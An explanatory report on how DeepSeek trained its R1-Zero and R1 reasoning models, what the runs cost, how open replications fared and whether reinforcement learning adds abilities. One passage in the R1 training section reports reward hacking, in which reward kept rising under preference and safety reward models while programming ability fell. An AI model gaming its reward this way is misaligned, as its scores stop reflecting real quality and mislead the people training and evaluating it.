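R1-Zero's score on the maths contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January paper and to 77.9% in the *Nature* version. The difference probably comes from the end of the run, after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. The score jumped, and training continued to step 10,400. Epoch AI had inferred from the graphs in the January paper that training lasted about 8,000 steps.

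In its announcement, OpenAI reported 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for a stronger version of o1 that it had not yet released. Reinforcement learning alone was enough to beat o1-preview easily on this contest.

The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands because longer answers were correct more often, though nobody had told it to write more. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, occurred occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents these habits as the model's own discovery, though training may partly have selected habits that V3-Base had already seen in the many worked solutions in its training text.

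R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and following instructions.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek did not repair R1-Zero. It went back to V3-Base and trained it again in four stages, using R1-Zero as a source of examples.

The first stage was fine-tuning on a few thousand starting examples. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each problem and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says in the supplement that the motive was mainly to improve the product, and warns that R1's vivid first-person reasoning primarily reflects the company's design choices.

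DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning a second time with the same method, but also rewarded the model for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse.

DeepSeek then used the improved model to produce a much larger set of examples. The model answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. Where no simple rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference solution. This produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. (It also trained six smaller models on these examples.)

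The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For questions without a checkable answer, the reward came from models trained to predict which response people would prefer or whether a response was safe. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 steps. When it used them for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, a failure known as reward hacking.

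Guo and colleagues give scores after each stage:

| Model | Maths contest (AIME 2024) | Graduate science questions | Programming contest rating | Following instructions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| V3-Base after the starting examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After the second reinforcement learning run | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
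| After fine-tuning on selected answers | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, after the last run | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero already had most of the finished R1's reasoning ability in maths and science, and it scored higher than R1 on the science questions. The later training stages made the model much better at programming contests and made it something people would want to use. A rival interested only in hard problems with checkable answers could have stopped at R1-Zero.

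DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on changes to large pieces of software, because testing each change takes a long time. On a benchmark of real software problems, R1 solved 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3, a much smaller gain than in maths. This fits R1's weaker results on WeirdML.

### The bill in hours and dollars

DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It reports costs in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

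| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, all stages | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total added for R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Adding reasoning to V3 to make R1 took 5.3% as many GPU-hours as training V3 itself. Training V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million in total. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the $294,000 with the figures reported for American models, but that sum covered only the reasoning training.

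The R1-Zero run accounts for more than two thirds of the added hours. A developer who could get good reasoning examples elsewhere would not need to repeat it.

The runs were also short. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips and R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, less than twelve days in all. Pretraining V3 took about 55 days on four times as many chips. Twelve days is a small part of the 130 between the releases of o1-preview and R1, so computing time for the final runs can't have been the main source of delay. DeepSeek presumably spent most of the period finding a method that worked, preparing problems and checks, and finishing V3.

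### Estimates of training compute

GPU-hours depend on the chip and on how well the developer uses it. To compare models trained on different hardware, researchers estimate the number of operations with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and each one takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of six. In a mixture of experts like V3, only the weights used for each token count, which is 37 billion of the 671 billion. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion weights would give a number 18 times too high.

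Compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated differently because the model generates its own training text. Before DeepSeek disclosed its settings, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI assumed 1,024 problems per step with 64 answers each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this the largest uncertainty in its estimate.

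Each training step actually used 32 problems with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, which is 1/128 of the number Epoch AI assumed. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. With Epoch AI's other assumptions, an average of 4,000 tokens per answer and 8 operations per active weight per token, the total is only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Training | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compared with V3's pretraining |
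|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| R1-Zero, Epoch AI's early estimate | 6.1 × 10²³ | 19% |
| R1-Zero, with the disclosed settings | about 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| o1's reasoning training, Epoch AI's guess | about 6 × 10²³ | 18% |

The GPU-hours also rule out the early estimate. Even if no chip were ever idle, 101,000 hours at the top speed Epoch AI assumes for an H800 would yield only 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The new figure is rough too, and probably somewhat low, because answers became longer towards the end of the run. But doubling the average answer length would only double the result.

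If the new figure is about right, the chips ran at only 1 or 2% of their top speed, against 23% in V3's pretraining. Such low efficiency is plausible because the model has to write its answers one token at a time, the longest answers delay the rest, and the programs that check code are slow. Counting operations therefore understates the cost of reasoning training, since developers pay for GPU-hours. R1-Zero took about 0.2% of V3's operations but 3.6% of its GPU-hours.

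Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1 took. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* tentatively used the early estimate for R1 as a baseline, because the two models had similar scores. It cautioned that o1 was probably larger, and so would have needed more compute, and that either company might have had the more efficient method. The estimate for R1 now looks about a hundred times too high, so it offers little support for the guess about o1. Other evidence suggests only that o1's reasoning training used little compute compared with the largest pretraining runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed this was true of all developers' reasoning training at the time.

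### What the headline costs leave out

DeepSeek states that the $5.6 million for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The $294,000 for R1 also excludes preparatory work, including experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different kind of chip, and failed attempts at step-by-step scoring and search. Neither the comparison of GRPO with PPO nor a run of more than 10,000 steps on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba is included in the R1 figure.

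The cost figure also leaves out staff. The *Nature* paper has almost 200 authors, though many of them probably spent most of their time on other work.

The rental price leaves out the cost of keeping a cluster available. At $2 an hour per chip, renting V3's 2,048 chips for a whole year would cost about $36 million, more than six times the price of the final V3 run. Most developers need such a cluster for much longer than one run, because they have to test ideas before committing to them. Outside estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

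Once DeepSeek had published what worked and what didn't, rivals no longer had to pay for the same failed experiments. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* similarly argues that DeepSeek itself had an easier job than OpenAI because it was following. A newcomer without chips or experienced engineers would still have to spend far more than $294,000, but that figure may be close to the additional cost for a company that already had a cluster, a team and a base model as good as V3.

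### What DeepSeek's own account can establish

Some of DeepSeek's claims are easy to check. Anyone can download R1 and test it, and the published files confirm the model's size and design. The gains in maths do not seem to come from memorised test questions. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the problems in the 2024 Chinese national school olympiad, against 43.2% for V3, and V3-Base's training text ends before that olympiad took place.

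The costs are harder to verify. The reported hours are consistent with the number of chips and the length of each run, and Epoch AI found V3's total, if anything, high for a model of this kind. The figures are therefore credible, but no outsider has published an audit of DeepSeek's records. Some details are also inconsistent. At 32 problems per step, 10,400 steps would use about 333,000 problems. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through its data, which implies about 208,000 different problems, more than twice the number of reasoning problems it lists. Either the list is incomplete or the description is inaccurate.

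Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all* notes that AI companies rarely submit their models to peer review. Reviewing R1 led DeepSeek to disclose the costs and many of the settings. But DeepSeek released only samples of its training problems and examples, so outsiders can't repeat the run exactly or search the full data for text from other companies' models. DeepSeek's account shows that its method was enough to reach scores similar to those of OpenAI's o1, but it can't show that OpenAI trained o1 the same way.

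None of these documents gives the date DeepSeek started work on reasoning, but the company had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview came out. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions that DeepSeek improved the V3 chatbot with reasoning examples from an R1 model, so some version of R1 existed before V3's release in December 2024. DeepSeek was already well prepared when OpenAI announced o1-preview, and a rival starting from nothing that day might have needed much longer than 130 days.

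## Experiments on reproducing reasoning training

Researchers trying to repeat DeepSeek's work did not have R1's full training data and code, so they had to supply their own training problems and code. Most had only enough computing power for much smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys these attempts.

Some groups tried to reproduce reasoning training by running reinforcement learning on a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Others used a form of distillation, fine-tuning a model on chains of thought that R1 or another reasoning model had already written. Success with fine-tuning shows how easily R1's abilities could be transferred to other models once R1 existed, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would have been to build R1.

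### Reinforcement learning on other base models

The cheapest attempt was TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, which used less than $30 of computing. The team trained a base model with 3 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on the Countdown number game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 25 + 7 × 3. The model learned to check and correct its own attempts.

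TinyZero reproduced the effect of reasoning training in one simple game, but the resulting model could not do R1's work. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* nevertheless presented it as a copy of R1.

The Chinese company ByteDance ran a more demanding test. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, on 17,000 maths problems. They reworded the problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without misreading it. The trained model scored 50.0% on the school maths contest AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's own run on the same base model and 79.8% for R1.

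DAPO is a modified version of GRPO that, among other changes, leaves out questions the model always or never answers correctly, because the model learns nothing from them. But the algorithm does not seem to have mattered much. Open-Reasoner-Zero used the older PPO algorithm on the same base model and scored 48.1%. The best result from this base model in the survey is 60.4%, for a method called VAPO. Several groups also dropped GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model and did no worse.

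The choice of problems mattered more. Zhang and colleagues observe that the successful projects selected problems their model solved only some of the time, and removed those whose answers a program could not check. They list 16 publicly downloadable problem sets, each with between about 1,000 and 773,000 problems. So within a few months of R1's release, a rival no longer had to write its own reinforcement learning tasks for maths and programming contests.

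### Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning

Open-R1, a project of the AI company Hugging Face, set out to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models, then R1-Zero, then R1. For the distilled models, it had R1 write two to four solutions to each of 220,000 maths problems and checked the answers. Fine-tuning on the best 94,000 problems worked better than using all of them, perhaps because the rest were easier. After this fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 36.7% on AIME 2024.

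Other groups found that far fewer examples could be enough. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, chose 1,000 questions for their difficulty, variety and quality, and paired each with a chain of thought. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their program could add the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct a mistake. This raised the score from 50% to 57%, above o1-preview's 44.6%.

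LIMO got 57.1% from the same starting model with only 817 examples, although these were selected from tens of millions of problems. Some of the solutions came from human experts and others from models, including R1.

Larger sets still gave better results. Starting from the same model, Bespoke-Stratos scored 63.3% with about 17,000 of R1's solutions, OpenThoughts scored 68.0% with 114,000, and Light-R1 scored 73.0% with fewer than 80,000 selected for difficulty.

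Luo, Tan and colleagues combined the two methods in DeepScaleR. They started from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion weights, and applied reinforcement learning on 40,000 maths problems. They first limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and 24,000, which saved computing early in the run. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, reports that the first stage needed only eight chips and the later ones needed 32.

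The whole run took 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which would cost about $7,600 at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek's procedure directly on a model of this size would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. That estimate was probably much too high, because R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, albeit on faster chips, and uses about 25 times as many weights for each token.

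| Project | Starting model | Training | Data | Reported AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning | Countdown game | None reported |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 problems | 50.0% |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | 94,000 problems with R1's solutions | 36.7% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | 1,000 worked solutions | 57% |
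| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | 817 worked solutions | 57.1% |
| DeepScaleR | R1's 1.5B distillation | Reinforcement learning | 40,000 problems | 43.1%, up from 28.9% |

### A stricter retest

All these scores come from the developers themselves, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the words a model happens to choose. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Running a model on a different type of chip could change its score by up to 8 points.

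They then retested many published models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on each AIME contest. They included the 2025 contest, which, unlike the 2024 one, was too recent for developers to have tuned their models to it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B distillation | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| The same with reinforcement learning: Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
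| The same with reinforcement learning: STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| The same with reinforcement learning: FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| The same with reinforcement learning: DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base model | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| The same with reinforcement learning: Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| The same fine-tuned on 1,000 of R1's solutions: s1.1 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
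| The same fine-tuned on 114,000 of R1's solutions: OpenThinker | 30.5% | 26.0% |

Most of the reinforcement-trained versions of the small distilled model showed no significant improvement. The 10–15% gains reported for the Open-RS models disappeared. FastCuRL and II-Thought improved modestly on the 2024 contest, but little of the gain carried over to the 2025 contest. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests, and even its score was six points lower than reported.

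Reinforcement learning worked better on base models, which had more room to improve. Oat-Zero also rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 easier problems. But its published AIME score of 43.3% came from a single attempt at each problem, and its improvement disappeared on the 2025 contest. Open-Reasoner-Zero's smaller model was the best exception, rising from 3.3% to 19.7% on the 2024 contest and from zero to 15.7% on the 2025 contest.

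Fine-tuning on R1's solutions gave steadier gains that held up on the newer contest. The retest also qualifies the claim that a thousand examples are enough. A model with 7 billion weights scored only 19.0% after training on s1.1's thousand examples, while the survey gives 56.7% for a model with 32 billion weights trained on the same examples.

The retest does not rule out improving a distilled model with reinforcement learning. It used so few problems that it could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and all seven versions trained for accuracy averaged higher than the original on the 2024 contest. (Two others were trained to give shorter answers.) Developers have also reported clear gains from longer or larger runs. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-weight model that improved from 55% to 62% within 500 steps after its developers doubled the length limit. Skywork raised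 the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight distillation from 72.6% to 79.7%, almost the same as R1's.

These gains may not extend to skills outside the training problems. In *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-weight distillation on maths problems alone. It reached 42.3% on AIME 2024, but its programming score stayed about the same. When they trained on both maths and programming problems, the programming score improved by 3.5%. A rival that wants a broadly capable reasoning model therefore needs suitable tasks for many skills, and the free collections mostly cover maths and programming.

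### How much the base model matters

DeepSeek tried its method on several base models, which helps show how much the base model contributes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early experiments with a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight mixture of experts repeatedly failed. As their answers grew longer, the models repeated themselves and gained nothing from the extra reasoning. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion weights or more.

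Three later runs each lasted about 10,000 steps. On AIME 2024, the much larger V3-Base reached 77.9%, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0%, and Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion weights, reached 22.3%. The training problems were not identical, but the method was much the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the base models.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning works well on recent base models because their training text already includes answers written by reasoning models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so it could not have learned from o1. After reinforcement learning, it still did much better than Alibaba's own instruction-trained version, which scored 7.9%.

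Size is only part of what makes a base model suitable. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 56.4% from reinforcement learning on its own 7-billion-weight base model, MiMo, more than DAPO achieved with a model over four times as large. *rSIM* (2025) found that Qwen models with half a billion weights, which showed no habits such as checking their work, hardly improved. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights already had some of these habits and learned to use them more.

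Distillation also works less well on smaller models. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples:

| Model | AIME 2024 | 500 maths problems | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
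| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |

The smallest model kept most of the ability to solve the easier maths problems but did poorly on science. The science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. A model can learn to reason step by step from a few hundred thousand examples, but a small one can store fewer of the facts it needs to reason about.

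DeepSeek also compared the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Distillation scored higher on every test, with 72.6% on AIME against 47.0% for reinforcement learning, 62.1% against 55.0% on science, and 57.2% against 40.2% on programming. For a developer with a modest base model and access to a better model's reasoning, distillation is cheaper and more effective. But someone has to train the better model first, and DeepSeek thinks going beyond it will still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

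### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The importance of the base model raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or makes it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

To separate the two, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If its chance of success on each try is *p*, then its chance of at least one success is

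$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, since 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73. A model that almost always fails on a single try can therefore look capable when it gets many tries.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems in a single try. Given 64 tries at each problem, it solves about 73% of them. Training then raises the single-try chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. The trained model solves 54% of the problems in a single try but only 60% in 64 tries. It is far more useful than the base model, although it can solve fewer of the problems.

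Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. The reinforcement-trained models won when they had one or a few tries, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. The results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on maths problems it had not trained on show the change during a run:

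| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 tries. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it might have written similar ones itself. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its solutions stayed well ahead of its base model however many tries both had.

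The base model could have reached some correct AIME answers by guessing. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. In five of six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

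The retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues is consistent with the same explanation, though they tested at most ten tries and did not find a consistent loss of variety. DeepScaleR beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one try but by only 0.2 points with ten. s1.1, which learned from R1's solutions, beat its starting model by 5.7 points with one try and 13.5 with ten.

#### Evidence for new abilities

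Yue and colleagues' runs were short and did not show whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for longer, reported that it did for some tasks. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's model learned to solve problems that its base model could not, in areas where the base model was weak, such as puzzles with shapes made out of letters.

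*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a clearer case, in which a Qwen model with 4 billion weights did not fully solve any problem from one family of puzzles in 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. It is hard to describe this as making an existing ability more reliable, at least in any practical sense.

The studies published in 2026 still reach different conclusions, partly because they test different things. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model could already solve all 29 within 64 tries before that training. Most of the early change inside the model concerned the format of its answers, but 2,000 further training steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

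*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found something similar with factual questions. Models trained with reinforcement learning recalled many more facts in a few tries, but their advantage shrank as the number of tries approached 256. The training seems to have made facts from pretraining easier to retrieve without adding many new ones.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the idea in a controlled setting. It fine-tuned models on examples of solving arithmetic problems forwards, backwards or both ways, then applied reinforcement learning on harder problems. Models trained on only one strategy improved on the problems that suited that strategy and made almost no progress on the others. The model trained on both reached nearly perfect accuracy.

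By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that the falling score over many tries results from training too long on problems the model can already solve. Some problems the base model never solved in 256 tries became solvable during training. A model trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries outscored its base model even with 256 tries.

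Studies of the models' internals have not settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies only 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active at the end. The two studies looked for different things.

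#### Reconciling the results

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers the best explanation of why the experiments disagree. In its experiments, which controlled what the models saw in pretraining, reinforcement learning added real ability, measured over 128 tries, only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do. Unusual puzzles often meet the first condition, but ordinary maths and programming problems mostly don't, because base models have seen so many of them.

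Reliability is also hard to distinguish from ability on long tasks. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million tries, so it will appear unable to solve the problem even after hundreds of tries. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that, by practising smaller tasks it can already solve, a model can build long chains of reasoning that its base model never produced.

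Making a model more reliable is valuable even if it gains no new abilities, because a correct answer that appears once in 50 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer.

The base model matters to a rival on either view. GRPO can't make progress if every answer is wrong, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that related algorithms have the same limit. Easier problems or partial rewards can help a weak model start learning.

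### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, often from the Qwen family, and tested them on maths. A well-equipped rival might do better, because DeepSeek's results improved so much with a better base model. A company with a base model like V3 should expect more from the same training than DAPO got from Qwen2.5-32B.

In other respects, these experiments make catching up look too easy. Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the fine-tuning projects reported properly removing test questions from their data, and one popular maths test had leaked into several public training sets. The tasks are also short and easy to check, so cheap replications have hardly tested training on the long software jobs that frontier models now do.

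Small distilled models also lack the breadth of the models they imitate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that they may do well on selected benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. Its author would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. The article also argues that rivals will probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, because copying another model's answers is unlikely to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task.

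The open replications show that DeepSeek's result can be reproduced and that the basic method spreads quickly. Within about three months, other groups matched or beat its 47.0% on Qwen2.5-32B using public problems and various algorithms. No run in the survey that started from that base model without R1's solutions came close to R1 itself. The runs that came close, such as Skywork and Light-R1, had learned from R1's solutions, so their speed depended on DeepSeek having first trained a much larger model.

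## Whether reasoning training stayed cheap after R1

DeepSeek added reasoning to V3 for about $294,000. The week after R1 came out, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that such low costs would not last. He argued that developers had only just started to scale up reinforcement learning, so raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. At this "crossover point", several companies could make a good reasoning model if they had a strong base model. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as developers raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

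Amodei heads Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to defend American controls on chip exports to China, so it suited him to treat DeepSeek's success as temporary. But later evidence can test his predictions that reinforcement learning would become much more expensive and that fewer companies would then manage to make good reasoning models.

### What developers spent

Before R1, DeepSeek used very little compute for post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training and 2,664,000 for pretraining. R1's reasoning training took 147,000 GPU-hours.

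The leading companies then scaled up reasoning training quickly. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and Epoch AI infers from OpenAI's chart that this refers to the reasoning training alone. In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. It used ten times as much compute for this as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Neither company gave a figure in dollars or operations.

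Chinese developers reported much smaller sums. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a three-week reinforcement learning run by the Shanghai company MiniMax on 512 H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is less than twice the figure for R1, and the resulting model was better overall than the original R1. At the end of 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to the cost of V3's original pretraining, DeepSeek spent at least $530,000 on post-training.

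Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, reversed the usual proportions by using more compute for its own training than had gone into the base model. It built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from this base, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base. For Composer 2.5, which used the same base, Cursor's share rose to 85% of the total, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), or nearly six times as much as the base.

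| Model | Date | Training added to the base model | Compared with the base model's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 H800-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 H800-hours | 5.5% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | 140,000 H100-hours | under 1% |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | about 260,000 H800-hours | not disclosed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | not disclosed | "pretraining scale" |
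| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | not disclosed | over 10% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | not disclosed | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | not disclosed | about 570% |

These figures do not all cover the same work. Cursor's include further pretraining on code. Nvidia's and MiniMax's cover only reinforcement learning, and Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on R1's solutions. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which had first learned from o3-mini's solutions. Its reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. A small budget can therefore mean that another company has already done much of the work.

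MiniMax's $534,700 also excludes the continued pretraining it did before reinforcement learning. The company trained its base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning in the text to 70%. The model uses 45.9 billion weights per token, so this took about 6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly two thirds of the compute for V3's whole pretraining. At DeepSeek's prices it would have cost over $3 million, about six times as much as the reinforcement learning.

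Repeated runs raise the cost of training. *Olmo 3* reports that post-training took about nine days and that each stage was run several times. It explains that reinforcement learning theory is less developed than pretraining theory, so developers have to experiment to find the best settings for each base model.

Costs clearly rose, but unevenly. OpenAI and xAI each reported a tenfold increase from one model to the next, while the disclosed Chinese budgets roughly doubled in a year. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists too little spending on post-training as one of three reasons why open models were falling behind on complex tasks.

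### What a tenth of the budget buys

How much a smaller budget hurts depends on how performance grows with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of the training, and every 100 steps they had the model answer each of these 16 times. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

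$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the share of correct answers at that point, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R_C approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For ScaleRL, the best recipe in the study, B was about 2. Suppose a leader spends ten times C_mid. Its model makes 1 / (1 + 0.1²), or 99%, of the possible gain. A rival with a tenth of that budget spends exactly C_mid and gets 50%. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

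| Leader's budget, in multiples of C_mid | Leader's share of the possible gain | Share for a rival with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99% |

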